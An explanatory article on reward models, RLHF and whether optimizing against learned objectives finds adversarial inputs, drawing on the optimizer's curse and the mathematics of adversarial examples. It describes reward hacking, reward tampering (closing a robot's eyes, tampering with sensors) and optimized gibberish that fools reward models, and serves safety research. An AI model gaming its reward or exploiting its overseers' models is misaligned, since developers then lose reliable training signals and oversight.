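# Optimizing against a learned objective finds its adversarial inputs

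## Reward models, policies and adversarial inputs

A learned objective is a scoring function that developers fit to data and then use as a target when they train an AI system. The best-known kind is the reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs an estimate of how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use learned objectives because they often cannot write a formula for what they want, such as one that separates helpful replies from unhelpful ones. Most people can say which of two replies they prefer, though, and a network can learn from thousands of these choices. The learned score is then used as a proxy for the intended objective, which is whatever the designers wanted it to measure.

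A long-running argument in AI safety research holds that every learned objective gives high scores to some bad inputs, and that a system trained to raise its score will drift toward them. Judging this claim takes some knowledge of how developers make a score and how they train a system against it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which one network learns from people's feedback what to achieve, and another learns how to achieve it. When applied to language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, without needing a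 learned objective.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Reward models are trained on human choices: annotators see a prompt with two or more answers and pick the best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for choices because people struggled to give consistent scores on a numerical scale. Choices are noisy too. When members of the team each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired annotators less often, 38% on one task and 46% on another.

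To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that one item beats another. Write r(x, y) for the score that the network gives to answer y on prompt x. The formula then puts the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ maps any difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that people prefer A. Equal scores imply 50%, and a difference of 3 implies about 95%.

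Training adjusts the network until the choices that annotators really made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison it reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The loss is also steeper in the second case, so a surprising choice pushes the two scores almost three times as hard as an expected one.

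Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 imply the same 73%. A statistical paper with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that comparisons can identify only differences between rewards. A score of 30 therefore means that the network rates the answer above another answer to the same prompt that scores 17, not that the answer is excellent. The network's rating may also be wrong.

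The loss also covers only the answers in the data set. The score for an answer unlike any of those depends on how the network happens to generalize, and no annotator has checked it. In the simplest tasks that Ziegler and colleagues studied, a language model continued a passage from a book by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly 10^113 different continuations of every passage. Their reward model for these tasks learned from as few as 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, or 20,000 texts in all. Most of the possible continuations are nonsense that no ordinary writer or model would produce, so a reward model can work well in daily use without anyone knowing how it scores them.

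### Classifiers, value functions and other learned scores

A classifier sorts inputs into categories and gives each category a probability. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as photographs tagged "lion" or "library". It becomes a learned objective when someone searches for inputs that raise one of its probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then used its log odds (the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative") as the reward for a model that continued book passages. A 73% probability of "positive" gives a reward of 1, and a 99.99% probability gives about 9.2. They noted that optimizing this reward without restraint would have produced incoherent text, since a classifier can sort real reviews without giving gibberish a low score.

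A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward that follows from a state or action. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point for every time step in which the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Its value function would take the current temperature, say 65°F, and estimate how many points are still to come. Developers usually fit value functions to the results of a system's own past behaviour, so the correct estimate changes as the behaviour changes. The estimate becomes an optimization target when a program picks the action with the highest estimated value.

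The research also covers two types of model related to reward models. A process reward model scores each step of reasoning instead of only the result. A judge model is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade another model's output, often by choosing the better of two answers.

### Optimizing a policy against a score

The system being trained is called the policy. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so the policy assigns a probability to every possible reply. Optimizing a policy against a score means shifting its outputs toward ones that score higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) names the two usual ways to do this, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

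In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. The language model itself does not change, which limits how far the method can shift the answers from what the model would usually produce. If the model gives an answer probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability at most n times p. With n at 100, an answer that had a one-in-a-billion chance has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being returned.

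In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy, often for thousands of batches. Because the changes compound, 200 updates that each raised the probability of some kind of answer by 10% would multiply that probability by about 190 million, enough to take it from one in a billion to about one in five. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, the model from which training began.

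Reinforcement learning is limited, though, by what the policy has tried. An answer that the policy never samples becomes more likely only if it resembles sampled answers that scored well.

### Two senses of "adversarial input"

The term "adversarial example" comes from research on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and people could hardly see the changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, also used the term for images from the data set with small, deliberately worst-case changes. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring data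 but fail on inputs that such data would rarely contain.

The change must be small so that the altered picture looks the same as the original. Its correct label then cannot have changed, so any new label must be a mistake. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the field, give a typical limit of 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. They point out that attacks on language models almost never have such a limit, because any input might draw out a harmful reply.

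Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already argued for a broader definition of adversarial examples that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They ranked attackers by how much freedom they have, from those who may only make undetectable changes to a given image to those who may submit any input. They also connected adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

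A policy in training sits near the unrestricted end of that scale, because it writes the whole text rather than altering a few letters of a good answer. Its output is the reward model's input, so the wider sense of "adversarial input" is the one that matters for rewards. In this sense, an adversarial input is one that a learned objective scores highly although it is bad by the intended objective, and that ordinary data would rarely or never contain. The last condition distinguishes it from a systematic bias, which is a consistent error on ordinary inputs, such as a preference for longer answers. The definition does not require a deliberate attacker, and training that only pursues a higher score can also find such inputs.

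The wider sense provides no nearby original for comparison, so researchers need another way to establish that a high-scoring input is bad. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second, more trusted score, which they call the gold reward. An attack succeeds if the reward model ranks one answer above another while the gold reward ranks them the other way round. Any such test is only as reliable as the trusted score. In artificial experiments the gold reward is a larger model whose scores are treated as correct, and in realistic ones human judges or strong language models take its place. Two answers of nearly equal quality can pass this test by chance, so the researchers added a stricter one in the artificial experiments: the answer must score above the average ordinary answer on the reward model and about two standard deviations below it on the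 gold reward.

An early experiment links the two senses. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would maximize a classifier's confidence, without requiring the search to start from a real picture. Within 50 rounds, they found images that looked like static to people but that a network for reading handwritten digits classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

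### Existence, reachability and harm

The argument about learned objectives conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether a learned objective has adversarial inputs at all (existence), whether a given training or search procedure would find them (reachability), and how much worse the results are by the intended objective once a policy produces them (harm).

Adversarial inputs can exist and still be very hard to find by chance. Szegedy and colleagues described their adversarial images as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit. In one comparison, they added random noise to images of digits until people could barely read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found a similar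 gap in a leading language reward model. Random strings of tokens received an average reward of −3.42, while gibberish found by optimization averaged up to 43.78. Answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.48.

How easily optimization finds an objective's flaws depends on the search method as well as the objective. When Nguyen and colleagues moved to a larger network trained on 1.3 million photographs, a search that altered pixels one by one mostly failed: after 20,000 rounds, the network's median confidence in the resulting images was 21.59% across 1,000 categories, although its confidence passed 99% in 45 of them. A search over regular, symmetrical patterns reached a median of 88.11% on the same network in a quarter of the rounds. Leike and colleagues note that a system acting in the world may not be able to give its reward model any input it likes, and may instead have to bring about a real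 sequence of observations that fools it. A language policy is less constrained because it writes the input directly, but its starting point and the KL penalty still limit which outputs it reaches.

The harm also varies widely. A policy that collapses into gibberish wastes a training run, but its developers will notice at a glance. A confident wrong answer that a reward model overrates can do more harm because it can pass inspection and reach users.

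Each kind of evidence covers only part of this. A mathematical proof can show that adversarial inputs exist for every objective that meets its assumptions, but it usually leaves open whether training would find them. A successful attack produces an adversarial input for one objective and shows that one search method can find it, though that method often has more freedom than a policy has in training. A training run gives direct evidence of whether a policy finds such inputs under one set of conditions, and of whether they cause harm if researchers also evaluate the outputs using human graders or a more trusted score. An audit of the outputs that a reward model overrated can show whether adversarial inputs or ordinary systematic biases raised the scores.

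## The argument as stated from 2016 onward

The argument has three premises:

1. A scoring function fitted to a finite set of examples makes errors on some inputs outside that set.
2. In a very large space of possible inputs, some of these errors are large and upward, so that certain bad inputs score higher than any good one.
3. Optimization favours high-scoring inputs whatever the reason for the score, so it also favours inputs that the function overrates.

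It follows that a policy trained hard enough against the score will produce bad outputs that score well.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Leike and colleagues point out that with infinite data from the right distribution, a large enough model could learn the correct reward, if only by storing every answer in a lookup table. Nobody can label that much data. Premise 2 is a much stronger claim, because having finite data does not guarantee that any error will be larger than the differences between good outputs. Optimization also moves the policy toward an error only when the reward model scores an answer too high. If it scores a good answer too low, the policy just misses that answer. Premise 3 does not specify how much optimization is "hard enough", which could be anywhere from ten samples to more than anyone will ever run.

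Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises:

| Evidence | What it tests | What would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical results | Premises 1 and 2: errors exist and can be large | A proof that a realistic learned score stays close to the truth on every input |
| Attacks on image classifiers | Premise 2, in the learned functions that researchers have attacked longest | A classifier that withstands attackers who may submit any image |
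| Direct attacks on reward models | Premise 2, in the functions that developers train against | A strong search that finds no bad answer with a top score |
| Training runs | Premise 3: ordinary training reaches the errors | True quality that keeps rising with the score under heavy training |
| Audits of overrated outputs | Whether the errors that training reaches are adversarial inputs or systematic biases | Overrated outputs that are mostly ordinary, such as long answers |
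| Tests of remedies | Whether developers can shrink the errors or weaken the selection | A cheap fix that survives further optimization |

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) covers several rows because it tests process reward models under three increasing levels of pressure: fixed edits to the reasoning, a gradient-based search for high-scoring inputs, and reinforcement learning. The edits and the search test for large errors, and the reinforcement learning shows whether a policy finds them during training.

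### The optimizer's curse

Premise 3 has a precedent in decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This holds even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning each is right on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate happens to be too high.

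In their illustration, which an Effective Altruism Forum entry titled *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each option's value has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

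The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, gave new figures after finding an error in their simulation. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 (they originally reported 0.22), and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and that option is the best one 98% of the time.

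People who optimize can be disappointed without being worse off, though. A reader commenting on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objected that they still do better on average than people who don't optimize, as long as some options are better than others. The corrected figures support this. With true values one standard deviation apart, picking the highest estimate yields on average at least 0.46 more than the middle value, which is the average from picking at random.

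The objection fails when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The essay *Goodhart's Curse*, named after AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad options will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so picking the option with the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random. A reward model has a similar problem if it judges ordinary text well but strange text erratically.

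Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the chooser adjusts each estimate toward what they expected beforehand, and adjusts unreliable estimates more. The essay replies that this requires knowing how unreliable each estimate is, and that a wide enough search will find the places where the chooser is wrong about this. It also concedes that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions under which the problem arises. For instance, if the score and the true value are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, picking the highest score is still the best way to get a high true value.

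### How rare errors become common outputs

More optimization can make a bad output more likely to be selected. Suppose that one in 10,000 outputs of a language model is bad but outscores every good one. Best-of-n sampling will return a bad output whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^n.

| Samples (n) | Chance that the best-scoring one is bad |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
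| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The reward model has the same flaw in every row. A developer who tested it with ten samples per prompt would probably call it reliable. The average score would keep rising as n grew, so the developer could not detect the flaw from the score alone.

The result depends on both how common the bad outputs are and how high they score. If they were one in a billion, even 100,000 samples would return one only 0.01% of the time. If they were still one in 10,000 but outscored only 99% of good outputs, the chance of returning one would peak at about 0.4%, near 100 samples, then fall toward zero, because a larger sample almost always includes a good output that scores higher. More optimization would then fix the problem, so the argument requires errors that reach the very top of the scale.

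### Learned rewards in *Concrete Problems*

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to learned rewards. They used the term "reward hacking" for ways of earning reward that defeat the designer's purpose, and listed six sources of it, including "abstract rewards". They argued that a sophisticated reward has to refer to abstract concepts, that neural networks may have to learn these concepts from data, and that such networks can have adversarial counterexamples. More generally, they argued, a learned reward with many input dimensions may be vulnerable to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one of them.

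They also described a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because the system benefits from any flaw that raises its reward, whether or not the designer intended the result. The system explores and adapts while the reward function stays fixed, so they suggested making the reward function an agent too. It could then search for situations that the learning system claims are high-reward but that a human would label low. But this checker would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, in a sense they called subtle.

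Amodei and colleagues wrote that adversarial counterexamples are only one form of reward hacking, so resisting them can solve only part of the problem. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and the reward function would then correctly score what the camera shows. A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain, even though that reward was not learned from data. An agent with enough freedom could also tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its score. They thought these problems might not arise in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could fix them without much harm, but expected them to become more serious as agents became more complex.

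### From a warning to a research priority

Two papers from 2018 clarified the terms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. How much the effect matters depends on how much optimization power goes into the proxy. Leike and colleagues separated reward gaming, in which an agent exploits errors in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They classed adversarial inputs as reward gaming. They wrote that better reward models could solve gaming in principle, but that uncertainty about whether this would work in practice was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They also cited successes with learned rewards in Atari games and simulated motor control.

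Their main addition was that people who keep giving feedback while an agent trains can spot its exploits and correct the reward model. In early experiments, agents had learned to exploit reward models that researchers had frozen before training. Continued feedback weakens the argument, because the reward model only has to be right about the outputs the agent is likely to produce before the next correction, rather than about every possible input.

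How much this helps depends on how well corrections generalize. A modest amount of feedback may be enough if labelling one exploit also removes thousands of similar ones. But if people have to label nearly every exploit separately, the policy may find new ones faster than people can label them, and the reward model will have saved little human effort.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave a shorter and more confident version of the argument. Two of the paper's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. If one neural network defines a learned utility function and another has the task of maximizing it, the paper argued, the second network would have an incentive to find and exploit any errors in the first. The 2016 paper had said that learned rewards "may be vulnerable"; this version treats exploitation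 as the expected result. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness and regular tests for loopholes, which made the argument a reason to fund and pursue a field of research. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they asked researchers in that field to look beyond tiny changes to images.

The passage leaves out Leike and colleagues' point that an agent acting in the world may be unable to bring about the inputs that would fool its reward model, and it does not specify how much optimization would be needed for exploitation. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the paper also avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and kept existential risks implicit so as not to put readers off.

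*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) added the converse claim, that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimize. This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 list, because an agent could still tamper with the hardware that runs such a model or with the sensors that supply its input.

### Living with vulnerable models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, extended the argument from reward models to any "helper" model that developers use to train or check a main AI system. It rated popular alignment methods by the risk that the main system would exploit its helpers, which it treated as a combination of ability and incentive. The incentive is strongest when the helper provides the training signal, because exploiting the helper then raises the quantity that training maximizes. It is much weaker when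 developers use the helper only to inspect a finished system. The adversary may be just a simple training algorithm, so the main system does not need to be clever or intend to cheat.

The essay estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. These are subjective guesses based on a lenient definition of "solved", under which attackers cannot in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Given these odds, the essay favoured methods that still work when the helper systems have flaws. One idea was to return the main system to an earlier checkpoint whenever people correct the overseer, then retrain it with the corrected overseer. The overseer would then have to resist only the exploits that people had already found.

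The essay also discussed harm, which the three premises leave out. In its example, a self-driving car's reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for a crash and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block whenever the car sees certain stickers on road signs. Optimization might well find this error, but the passenger would lose only some time. The essay acknowledged that most research on adversarial examples had studied settings very different from those that matter for alignment.

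### Restatements in 2026

Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish outscored answers by GPT-5, apply the argument to current practice. They describe a reward model as a proxy learned from limited preference data and say that training against it amplifies its errors. They recorded low scores for random gibberish, so the large upward errors lie in particular patterns rather than in strange text generally, which makes premise 2 more precise. Unlike a normal training run, however, their search for these patterns used no KL penalty and converted the attacking model's fluent answers into other tokens before the reward model scored them. The result is therefore strong evidence that such errors exist but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces outputs that exploit them.

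*AI Finds A Way* (August 2026) makes the broadest version of the argument. It claims that approximations of safety or alignment will almost certainly be vulnerable to reward hacking, particularly when developers rely on automated oversight. Developers can build automated defences against each new exploit, but those defences may game their own objectives, or the models they oversee may game the defences. The paper compares this regress to the argument in Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that objectives for sufficiently hard tasks are inherently deceptive. That claim covers hand-written objectives as well as learned ones, so it does not depend on premise 1. It is also harder to test, because a search for errors in one fitted function can neither confirm nor refute a claim about objectives in general.

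## Mathematical results on whether adversarial inputs must exist

The mathematical results that come closest to settling whether every learned objective has adversarial inputs are about image classifiers. Most of them address whether a correctly classified image can always be changed slightly so that it gets a wrong label. That is a narrower question than whether a reward model must give a top score to something bad.

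### Small changes that add up

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It applies to a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that an attacker may change every input value by at most ε. The most effective change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so the score rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

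A larger input adds more terms to this sum without making any single change more visible. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the score is the log odds of a category, a rise of 5.9 takes the category's probability from 5% to 95%.

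Random changes of the same size have little effect, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the average effect is zero and the typical effect (one standard deviation) is about 0.015. The deliberate change has 388 times that typical effect. This is why a classifier can work despite heavy noise but fail after a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

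Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. A version of the same one-step calculation also fooled a neural network on 89.4% of digits. They attributed this to networks being designed to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train.

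None of this proves that adversarial inputs must exist. A linear score cannot stay constant around each training example and still give different examples different scores, but a deep network with enough units can. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point themselves, and added that training is not guaranteed to find such a network.

### Errors in high dimensions

A second argument makes no assumption about the type of model. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, developed it on the artificial task of telling which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. However, a search restricted to the inner sphere, where the correct answer is known for every point, found misclassified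 points at an average distance of 0.18 from where it began. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is concentration of measure, the fact that in many dimensions a region covering even a small share of certain spaces lies close to almost every point in them. For a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the argument runs as follows:

1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 in size.
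2. Pick any direction and call it north. A point's height above the equator is then one such coordinate, so almost the whole surface lies in a narrow band around the equator.
3. Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. By a known theorem of geometry, the arrangement that keeps these errors furthest from other points on average is a single round cap at a pole.
4. Heights follow roughly a normal distribution, and 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must therefore reach down to a height of about 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10.
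5. A typical point, near the equator, is only about 0.10 away from an error, whatever the classifier.

On a three-dimensional globe, the edge of a cap covering 1% of the surface would be 1.27 radii from the equator. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to one in 10 million, would raise the limit from 0.10 to only about 0.23 radii. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs and measured distances close to the limit in all three.

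However, the argument applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) points out that the sphere task has an easy and robust solution, measuring a point's distance from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues had trained a simpler network that solved the task perfectly when given unlimited data. When trained on a million examples, the same network learned a badly warped boundary, but its errors were too rare to show up in 20 million random tests.

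Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, which they treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Their theorem covers any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With at least the following probability, a random image from that class either has the wrong label already or lies within a distance ε of an image with a different label:

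1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the ratio of the class's peak density to the density of images spread evenly over the cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1 and a change of length 1 is enough at least 99.97% of the time. For comparison, the diagonal of a cube with 150,528 dimensions has length 388.

Real classes of images are far from evenly spread. If every pixel value in a class stayed within one half of its range, U would be at least 2^150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 129, a third of the diagonal. A change that large could turn the image into a picture of something else. This would still be a successful attack under the theorem's definition, which requires only that the classifier's label change.

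Shafahi and colleagues concluded that robustness depends more on the data than on the number of dimensions. Replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels adds thousands of dimensions, but the limits on robustness only grow in proportion to the size of the image. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data set, the attacker's strength and the distance measure. They still suspected that the limits for complex images are far worse than people would expect.

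### The gap between the limits and trained models

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limits for real data sets. They searched for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong. The set had to contain about the same share of images as a trained model ordinarily misclassifies, with few other images close enough for an attacker to move into it. If a classifier erred only on this set, its error rate under attack would be the share of images already in the set or close enough to be moved into it.

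| Data set and allowed change | Best arrangement of errors found | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 per pixel | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, total length 1.5 | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 8/255 per pixel value | 29.21% | 52.96% |

Concentration could therefore account for most of the first model's errors under attack, but for only about a tenth of the second model's and just over half of the third's. These shares may be too high, because the search could have missed better arrangements of the errors. The trained models date from 2018 and 2019, and the search doesn't show how to train a classifier that makes its errors in the places it found.

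Gilmer and colleagues had already found a similar gap. They constructed a set covering 1% of MNIST images that lay 6.59 away from the others on average, but the nearest errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, also says that concentration is probably not enough to explain practical adversarial examples, so something about the data or the training must account for the rest.

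### Accuracy traded for robustness

One possible reason for adversarial inputs is that accurate classifiers have to rely on fragile evidence. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. With 10,000 weak features, each one might have the same sign as the label just 51.2% of the time, but their average would have the right sign 99.9% of the time. If each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1, an attacker who shifts them all by 0.06 toward the wrong label makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

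A classifier could avoid this by using only the strong feature, but it would then be right only 95% of the time. By the theorem, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ can be right under attack at most 19δ of the time, which is 19% for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy. More data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is part of the task itself.

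Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images from different categories are separated. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different categories differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while experiments usually let attackers change each value by only 0.031. They proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust when categories are separated in this way. The classifier picks the category nearest to the picture, so if the categories are at least 0.212 apart, no change smaller than 0.106 can alter its answer. The proof does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the categories in that task overlap.

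*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raised a further objection to the task by considering a case in which the strong feature already points to the wrong label. Once the attacker has shifted the weak features too, all the evidence favours that label, so a classifier that chooses it is hardly making a mistake.

However, the classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof requires the full extent of each category, including pictures nobody has taken, and developers have only samples. The networks they trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified about 93% of attacked training pictures but only 44% of attacked test pictures. So there may well be a robust classifier that existing methods can't learn from the available data.

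### Hard computations and small networks

Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons for this failure: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argued against the second reason by proving that, under standard assumptions about the data, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists, but the procedure for identifying it may take exponentially long.

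Their main theorem shows that the third reason is possible. They constructed a task in which a simple linear classifier is accurate and a robust classifier also exists, but the number of steps needed to learn a robust one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The result covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, including the usual training methods for neural networks, and does not depend on any unproven conjecture about computation. But it concerns one specially built family of tasks, and no one has proved that recognizing photographs or judging answers belongs to it.

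Another possibility is that adversarial inputs exist because networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks that fit every training example, including the noise. Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters. They proved that fitting them smoothly, so that small changes to the input never cause large changes in the output, takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so, ignoring constant factors, fitting them takes around 50,000 parameters and fitting them smoothly takes around 154 million.

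This law assumes that the data are spread out roughly as in the sphere argument. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that around n parameters may be enough to fit some data smoothly. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which reviews later extensions, reports a lower limit on steepness for general data that grows only as n^(1/d). For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, this is 1.004, which is almost no constraint. Extra parameters make a smooth fit possible, but ordinary training may still produce a jagged one.

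### Features in superposition

The newest explanation applies the linear explanation to features inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. Each feature then slightly activates others. This rarely matters on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 40 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.05 with a target feature, activating them all at half strength adds 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1 to the target's reading, as if the target were fully present.

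Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task where they controlled the number of dimensions. When the network had one dimension for each category, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). The overlaps also explained why an attack on one network often works on another. Attacks carried over 5% of the time between networks that had arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when the training data had forced similar arrangements.

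The account was weaker on real images. In CIFAR-10 classifiers that had to represent ten categories in two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89. With ten dimensions it fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but had not been shown to be necessary.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further, arguing that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarially trained versions appeared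 to have less of it, judging by how accurately a second network could break their activity down into separate features. If superposition is the main cause, robustness involves a lasting tradeoff, because a network without superposition can represent fewer features.

### What carries over to rewards

In these theorems, any wrong label is a failure, even if it scores only slightly higher than the correct one. The argument about rewards requires a stronger kind of failure, in which a bad answer scores higher than the good ones. None of the results so far proves that such an answer must exist. The theorems also restrict the attacker to small changes, whereas a policy can write anything. Smoothness helps against small changes but helps much less here, because a smooth score can still rise steadily toward a bad answer far from the training data.

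The linear explanation applies most directly to reward models. A reward model usually computes its score as a linear function of the network's final internal features, so weak signs of quality can add up. If each of 100 such signs adds 0.05, an answer with all of them scores 5 points more than an answer with none. For that difference, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 99.3% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. As in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the signs may indicate quality in ordinary answers but not in an answer that a policy has filled with them.

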